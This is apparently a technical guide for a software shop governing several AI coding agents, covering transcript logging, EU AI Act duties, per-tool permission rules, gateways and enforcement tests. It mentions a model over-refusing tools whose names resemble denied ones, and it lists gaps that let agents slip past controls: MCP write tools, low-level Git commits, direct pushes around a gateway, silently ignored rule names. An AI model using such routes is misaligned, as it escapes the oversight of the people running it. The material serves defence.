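The more a log records, the more damage a leak can do. A session transcript can contain a password that the agent read from a configuration file, or a customer's complaint with her name and address. The transcript also shows what a developer asked for and when, which is personal data about the developer. Streaming transcripts to a monitoring system lets everyone with access to that system read them, including people with no permission to read the original files.

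Removing secrets before storage helps, but a filter that looks for known password formats will miss unusual ones. It may also remove details that an investigator needs. If the shop finds a working credential in a transcript, it should both delete the text and replace the credential, because the shop can't know who has already copied it.

Removing an entry from the middle of a hash chain breaks the chain, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally bars companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. The shop can avoid this conflict by storing transcripts separately and putting only each transcript's hash in the log. The chain then stays valid when the shop deletes a transcript, and while the transcript exists, its hash shows whether anybody has altered it.

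Hashing a short piece of personal data on its own protects it much less, because anyone with a list of customers' email addresses can hash each one and look for a match. The shop's record uses identifiers such as `user-0417` instead, and a separate, restricted table links them to names. Those identifiers still count as personal data while the table exists, but fewer people can read the names.

The shop could reasonably keep event entries for several years and transcripts for a few months, with longer periods for sessions that changed `payments/` or `auth/`. Investigators looking into the refund in May would then still have the transcript from October.

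### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must also keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Neither article requires a hash chain or an outside copy of the logs.

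These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

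Even then, the duties don't clearly cover coding agents, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their use. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the classification that places coding agents among high-risk systems. If an agent writes part of a credit-scoring system, the logging duty applies to the scoring system and the events it generates in use, but doesn't obviously extend to the session that produced the code. An agent that a company used to rate developers' performance from their transcripts, however, could come under the Act's employment category.

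A company preparing for a duty to keep logs for six months should not rely on GitHub's standard views. The audit log covers 180 days, but six months is at least 181, and the administrators' list of agent sessions covers only 28 days.

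## Applying one policy across several agent tools

GitHub's agent logs cover Copilot far better than an agent that a developer runs on her own machine. Rules also cover some agents better than others. Suppose the shop's developers use Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot cloud agent, and the shop wants one rule that stops all four from changing `.github/workflows/` without approval from the platform team, which owns the folder.

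Only the repository's rules can require approval from the platform team specifically. A permission prompt in Claude Code or Codex goes to whoever is running the session. For those two tools, the shop must choose between a looser rule that lets any developer approve the agent's edits to the folder and a stricter one that blocks those edits entirely. The table below uses the stricter rule.

Cursor instead lets a company attach hooks to tool calls, commands and file access, according to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026). The shop would therefore have to write the rule as a small program.

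| Agent tool | Location of the rule | Who can override it | What it covers | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `Edit(//work/shop/.github/workflows/**)` in the managed deny list | Whoever controls the managed settings | Built-in file tools and common file commands, plus other programs if the sandbox is on | Whatever the shop's own hook records |
| Codex | `".github/workflows" = "read"` in a permission profile | A user who may select another profile | Local commands and the programs they start | Whatever the shop's own hook records |
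| Cursor | A hook script | Anyone who can edit or remove the script | The events that the script handles | Whatever the script records |
| Copilot cloud agent | A code owner line and the ruleset on `main` | Repository administrators and anyone on the bypass list | Merges into `main`, from any tool | Sessions, pushes and pull requests, but not file names |

The Codex row depends on where the shop keeps the profile. A team can commit its settings to the repository in `.codex/config.toml`, but Codex loads that file only if the developer trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. Vaughan's personal blog post *Permission Profiles End-to-End* (2026) notes that developers can override those settings with command-line options. The organisation's managed requirements are therefore a safer place for the rule. OpenAI describes profiles as limits on local commands, so they may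 not restrict Codex sessions in the cloud.

GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) describes a log event that records when a Copilot session starts, finishes or fails. The three local tools don't produce this event, so the shop would have to combine four kinds of record to answer a simple question such as "which agents tried to edit a workflow last week?"

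### Rules that don't carry over

It is easy to put a shared rule in an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md`, but some tools may never load the file. GitHub's governance guidance includes a suitable rule: "Do not modify CI/CD workflow files without explicit approval." (CI/CD is the automated testing and deployment of code.) GitHub warns that support for `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `GEMINI.md` differs between cloud agents and code editors, so the same repository can produce different behaviour in each. It advises teams to test the files in every environment and document which ones work. Even when a tool loads the file, the rule only influences the model and is not enforced.

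Agents can also change a workflow without touching the developer's disk, because GitHub's MCP server gives them tools that write directly to a repository. Claude Code's `Edit` rules don't cover those tools. The shop can deny an MCP tool by name, but it can't use a settings file to deny the tool only for `.github/workflows/`. The path would go in brackets, and Claude Code skips any MCP rule that contains them. Anthropic says Claude Code lists the skipped rule in a dialog when an interactive session starts, but nobody would see that dialog during an unattended run.

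Limiting which MCP servers agents can use is only a partial fix. GitHub lets a company publish a registry of approved servers and restrict agents in developers' editors to those servers. According to GitHub's guidance, however, the registry matches servers by name, users can bypass it, and it doesn't apply to Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's machines. GitHub considers rulesets that protect `mcp.json` files the main technical control, but these don't apply to the cloud agent either.

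Other rules fail because they use a plausible but wrong name. Claude Code would accept `Write(.github/workflows/**)` but never apply it to an edit, as with `Write(docs/**)`. Similarly, `Grep(docs/**)` doesn't stop the Grep tool from searching `docs/`, and a `.claudeignore` file has no effect. A misspelt tool name in a deny rule is less dangerous because it usually produces a warning at startup.

*Codex CLI Permission Profiles* (Vaughan, 2026) lists `.git/`, `.agents/` and `.codex/` as the folders that Codex keeps read-only by default. The list does not include `.github/`, which a developer could easily assume is also read-only.

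### A central gateway

A gateway is a program between the agents and an outside service that applies one set of rules to every call. In a *Tutorial* from Databricks, a data-platform company, an administrator connects a coding agent to GitHub through a Databricks service, attaches a policy that blocks write operations, and checks that the service logs every call. If all four agent tools used such a gateway, the shop would write the policy once, and a fifth tool would need no new rule.

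The gateway controls only traffic that passes through it. An agent that runs `git push` in a shell connects to GitHub directly, so the gateway neither blocks nor logs the push.

GitLab, a code host that competes with GitHub, has built similar controls into its platform for its own Duo agents. In GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026), the company argues that governance has to be part of the platform rather than a later addition, which is also an argument for buying its platform. Administrators give each agent tool, in the sense of a single action such as creating a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), one of three modes:

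| Mode | Effect |
|---|---|
| Always Allow | The action runs without a prompt |
| Always Ask | The user has to approve or reject the action |
| Always Deny | GitLab hides the action from the agent |

GitLab sensibly lets a project make its group's rules stricter but not looser, and gives the agent no tools if a persistent error prevents it from working out the rules. The default is less clear. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* in one place gives "ask" as the default for writing and deleting, but in another gives "allow" whenever nobody has set a rule, so a company should set the modes explicitly. Each mode applies to a whole action, so a rule on creating commits can't distinguish a commit that changes a workflow from one that changes a help page.

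Even within GitLab's own product, the rules did not fully cover several kinds of agent session last summer. The June documentation said they covered flows, GitLab's term for automated agent tasks. By July, GitLab's *Agent tool governance* excluded flows that run on CI/CD runners, the machines that test and deploy code, because the three modes have no effect there. According to GitLab's *duo_workflow_local_tool_governance*, enforcement for sessions on developers' own machines was still behind a switch in August, with steps left to finish before general release. A GitLab bug report from the same month warned that the client program could in principle turn "ask" into advance approval.

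GitLab's agents could create a merge request through `create_merge_request` or, on GitLab's MCP server, through `save_merge_request`. Denying `create_merge_request` left the MCP route open. According to a GitLab merge request that proposes a fix, 20 actions are available by both routes, 11 under the same name and 9 under different names. Before the fix, a deny rule didn't apply to the MCP route even when the names matched. GitLab's engineers put the fix behind a switch that is off by default.

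The merge request also left outside agents for separate work. These agents matter most to a company with several agent tools, because GitLab's MCP server lets tools such as Claude Code and Cursor act on a user's behalf. Koch, who reviewed GitLab's documentation in September, says the allow, ask and deny policies cover outside agents connected through that server. Because the merge request left these agents out, a company should test this coverage before relying on it.

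GitLab's log has similar limits. The beta release of tool governance records every approval decision, according to GitLab's release notes. GitLab's AI Gateway, which handles the agents' sessions, produces fuller records. If a company runs its own AI Gateway, the dashboard stays empty until someone turns on forwarding, and GitLab stores no session data until someone turns on storage (GitLab's *Audit AI events*). The records are well designed because, by default, each event names the agent's service account as its author and identifies the person who started the session.

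A gateway works best when agents cannot bypass it. The shop could keep its GitHub credentials in the gateway, give the agents none, and use the sandbox to block direct connections. The agents would then have to push code through the gateway too, so it would need to handle Git traffic as well as MCP.

### A shared meaning for approvals and evidence

The form of approval also differs across the four agent tools. It can be a developer pressing a key in Claude Code, a classifier's decision in auto mode or a code owner's review on GitHub. Koch proposes a common contract, the Agile-V Assurance Spine, that would define what each kind of record can prove and when a change may go ahead. Existing agent tools would still do the work and supply the evidence.

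Suppose the shop requires two things of a workflow change $c$: "tests passed" and "owner approved". These form the set $\text{Req}(c)$. Each item of evidence $e$ comes from a source, such as a test runner or GitHub, and claims to establish some properties. The shop decides beforehand which properties each source can establish, written $\text{Cap}(\text{source}(e))$. The evidence is sufficient if:

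$$
\text{Req}(c) \subseteq \bigcup_{e} \big(\text{properties}(e) \cap \text{Cap}(\text{source}(e))\big)
$$

The union includes only passing evidence that relates to claim $c$. A failed test for the same claim blocks the change, even if another test passed. The system rejects any model's review that reports the owner's approval of the change, because a model isn't a valid source for a person's approval.

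The evidence must also refer to the exact commit and policy version. Koch distinguishes five levels of independence, from an agent that checks its own work to a separate organisation or qualified person. An approver with separate authority must be an authenticated party who cannot change the code, the policy or the criteria. A second model with a different prompt doesn't count as one. Just before the merge, the system rechecks the commit, the policy and the approval, much as Jing's executor does before it runs a script.

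Ideally, the shop could state its workflow rule once and get the same decision whichever tool made the change. This would require vendors to agree on a record format, or somebody to write and maintain an adapter for each tool. Koch has published reference code with tests, but has not tried it live in Codex, Claude Code or Copilot and has no evidence that it reduces defects. The planned next step is to connect at least two agent tools and check whether the decisions match.

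Koch's review, which closed on 23 September, found no public system that offered the whole contract. The shop can still use the distinction between kinds of evidence, for example by stating in its policy that a passing test or a model's review never counts as the owner's approval.

### Limits that every tool shares

The shop can enforce its workflow rule without waiting for vendors to agree, because every agent, whichever tool it uses, runs commands on an operating system, needs a credential to reach GitHub, and has to pass the repository's rules to get a change into `main`.

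Of these limits, only the code owner rule matches the shop's policy exactly, including who must approve. For workflows, though, requiring approval at merge can be too late, because GitHub can run a changed workflow from an unmerged branch, and that workflow may have access to deployment passwords. Copilot's workflow runs wait for a person's approval by default, but runs from a branch that Claude Code pushes through an ordinary account don't.

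The shop should therefore also stop most agents from pushing workflow changes. It can do this with the push rule on listed paths, or by withholding the separate permission that GitHub requires before a token can change workflow files. An agent whose token lacks that permission can still push changes to the rest of the repository. The infrastructure agent needs an exemption because its job includes proposing workflow changes, but workflows that run from its branches should have no access to deployment passwords.

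Enforcing this rule through the operating system is cruder. The shop could make `.github/workflows/` read-only for the account that runs the agents, which would stop all three local tools from editing workflows directly. But this would also disrupt some ordinary work, because Git couldn't switch to a branch that contains a different version of a workflow. An agent could still use Git's low-level commands to build a commit with a changed workflow without altering the file on disk.

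None of these layers can distinguish a corrected comment from a new deployment command. But they don't depend on four vendors interpreting a rule the same way, so the shop should rely on them for enforcement and treat the agent tools' own rules as an early check. A misconfigured Cursor hook would then probably lead to a rejected push rather than a changed deployment.

### Testing the rule

The shop can test all four tools with one harmless edit, such as adding a comment to `.github/workflows/deploy.yml` in a test copy of the repository.

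| Agent tool | What the tester asks for | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with the sandbox on | Edit the file directly, then through a Python script | The file stays the same both times |
| Codex | The same two edits | The file stays the same both times |
| Cursor | The same two edits | The file stays the same both times, if the hook also catches indirect writes |
| Copilot cloud agent | Open a pull request with the edit, which somebody outside the platform team approves | GitHub blocks the merge |

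The tester should also have each local tool commit and push the edit, since the shop relies on GitHub to reject that push. After every attempt, she compares the file on disk with the original and checks the branch on GitHub.

The model's own account is not enough to show that the policy blocked an action. GitLab's engineers noticed that their system puts the list of denied tools into the model's prompt, and the model then also refuses to use tools with similar names. A tester who read only the chat would mistake the model's own refusal for a block by the policy. The test passes if the agent tool blocked a real attempt and fails if the file changed. If the model never tried, the result is inconclusive and the tester should repeat the request more directly.

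GitLab's test plan for its fix is a good template. The tester runs the same prompt three times, and the tool should run with no rule, disappear with "deny" and wait for approval with "ask". The run without a rule shows that the model attempts the action. The tester starts a new chat after each change because an open session keeps its old rules. The tester also switches the new feature off, and the tool runs again even though the deny rule is still in the database. A list of saved rules is therefore poor evidence of what GitLab is enforcing.

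Tests should use the same settings as staff machines. GitLab's standard development set-up has enforcement off, which hides both the original bug and the fix.

Updating a tool can change how it enforces the same policy. Before version 2.1.246 of Claude Code, a session moved to another folder with the `/cd` command didn't use that folder's settings or hooks until the developer resumed the session. Before version 2.1.268, a deny rule that named a folder through a symbolic link didn't protect files that the agent reached by their real path.

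The keywords used to write rules also change. OpenAI's original code for permission profiles, in a change titled *config*, used `:project_roots` for the project folder, but its July documentation used `:workspace_roots`. In April, *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* (Vaughan, 2026) gave `none` as the value that blocks reading, but by July OpenAI's documentation used `deny`. A team that copies an old profile should test it first.

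GitLab recommends reviewing its governance checklist every release cycle. For the three local tools, the shop can do better by holding back each update until the tests pass. GitHub updates Copilot cloud agent on its own servers, so the shop can't hold back those updates and should instead run the tests on a schedule, perhaps every night.

### Tools that staff install without approval

The shop can't write permission rules for a tool it doesn't know about. If a developer installs a new agent in her code editor and runs it under her own account, no managed settings apply, and GitHub's log will probably show its work as hers. The code owner rule still applies to `main`, and so does the push rule unless she is on its bypass list.

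Code hosts offer some control over agents that run on their platforms. GitHub advises companies to keep third-party agents disabled until someone has reviewed them. GitLab's catalogue used to let project maintainers enable public agents without an administrator's approval, and the agents' outside authors could change their instructions at any time (GitLab's *Admin Control to Restrict External/Public Catalog Content*). Administrators can now hide agents from outside the company and stop staff from creating their own (GitLab's *PMM What's Shipping*). Neither setting affects a program running on a developer's laptop.

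On laptops, the shop could use its device-management software to list or block unapproved agent tools. It could also deny developers' everyday accounts the right to push workflow changes, so that an unknown agent using such an account can't push them either. A ban alone might just encourage people to hide what they use. They would have less reason to hide new tools if the shop had a quick approval process that required each tool to pass the workflow tests before anyone used it on the shop's code.

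### Who maintains the rules

Separate rules for each tool create a lot of upkeep. The shop's role table has six rows, so with four agent tools the shop may have to write and test $6 \times 4 = 24$ settings, and each new tool adds six more. This is another reason to put the important rules in the repository.

GitHub and GitLab both favour minimum rules set centrally, which teams can add to. GitHub suggests that company-wide owners keep control of security-sensitive settings and delegate daily management of agents to "AI managers", a custom role. It also warns against centralising too much, because generic instructions frustrate teams and add text to every request. GitLab wants one policy for the whole organisation rather than separate team habits, and its system lets the owner of a top-level group set the shared rules.

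The shop's payments and security teams should decide which changes are dangerous, since they know the code. The platform team can turn those decisions into settings and run the tests. It could keep a single file that lists each rule, its setting in every tool and the date of the last successful test, and protect that file with a code owner line. Each agent tool needs a named person who reads its release notes. If nobody will do this for a tool, the shop shouldn't approve that tool for high-risk code.
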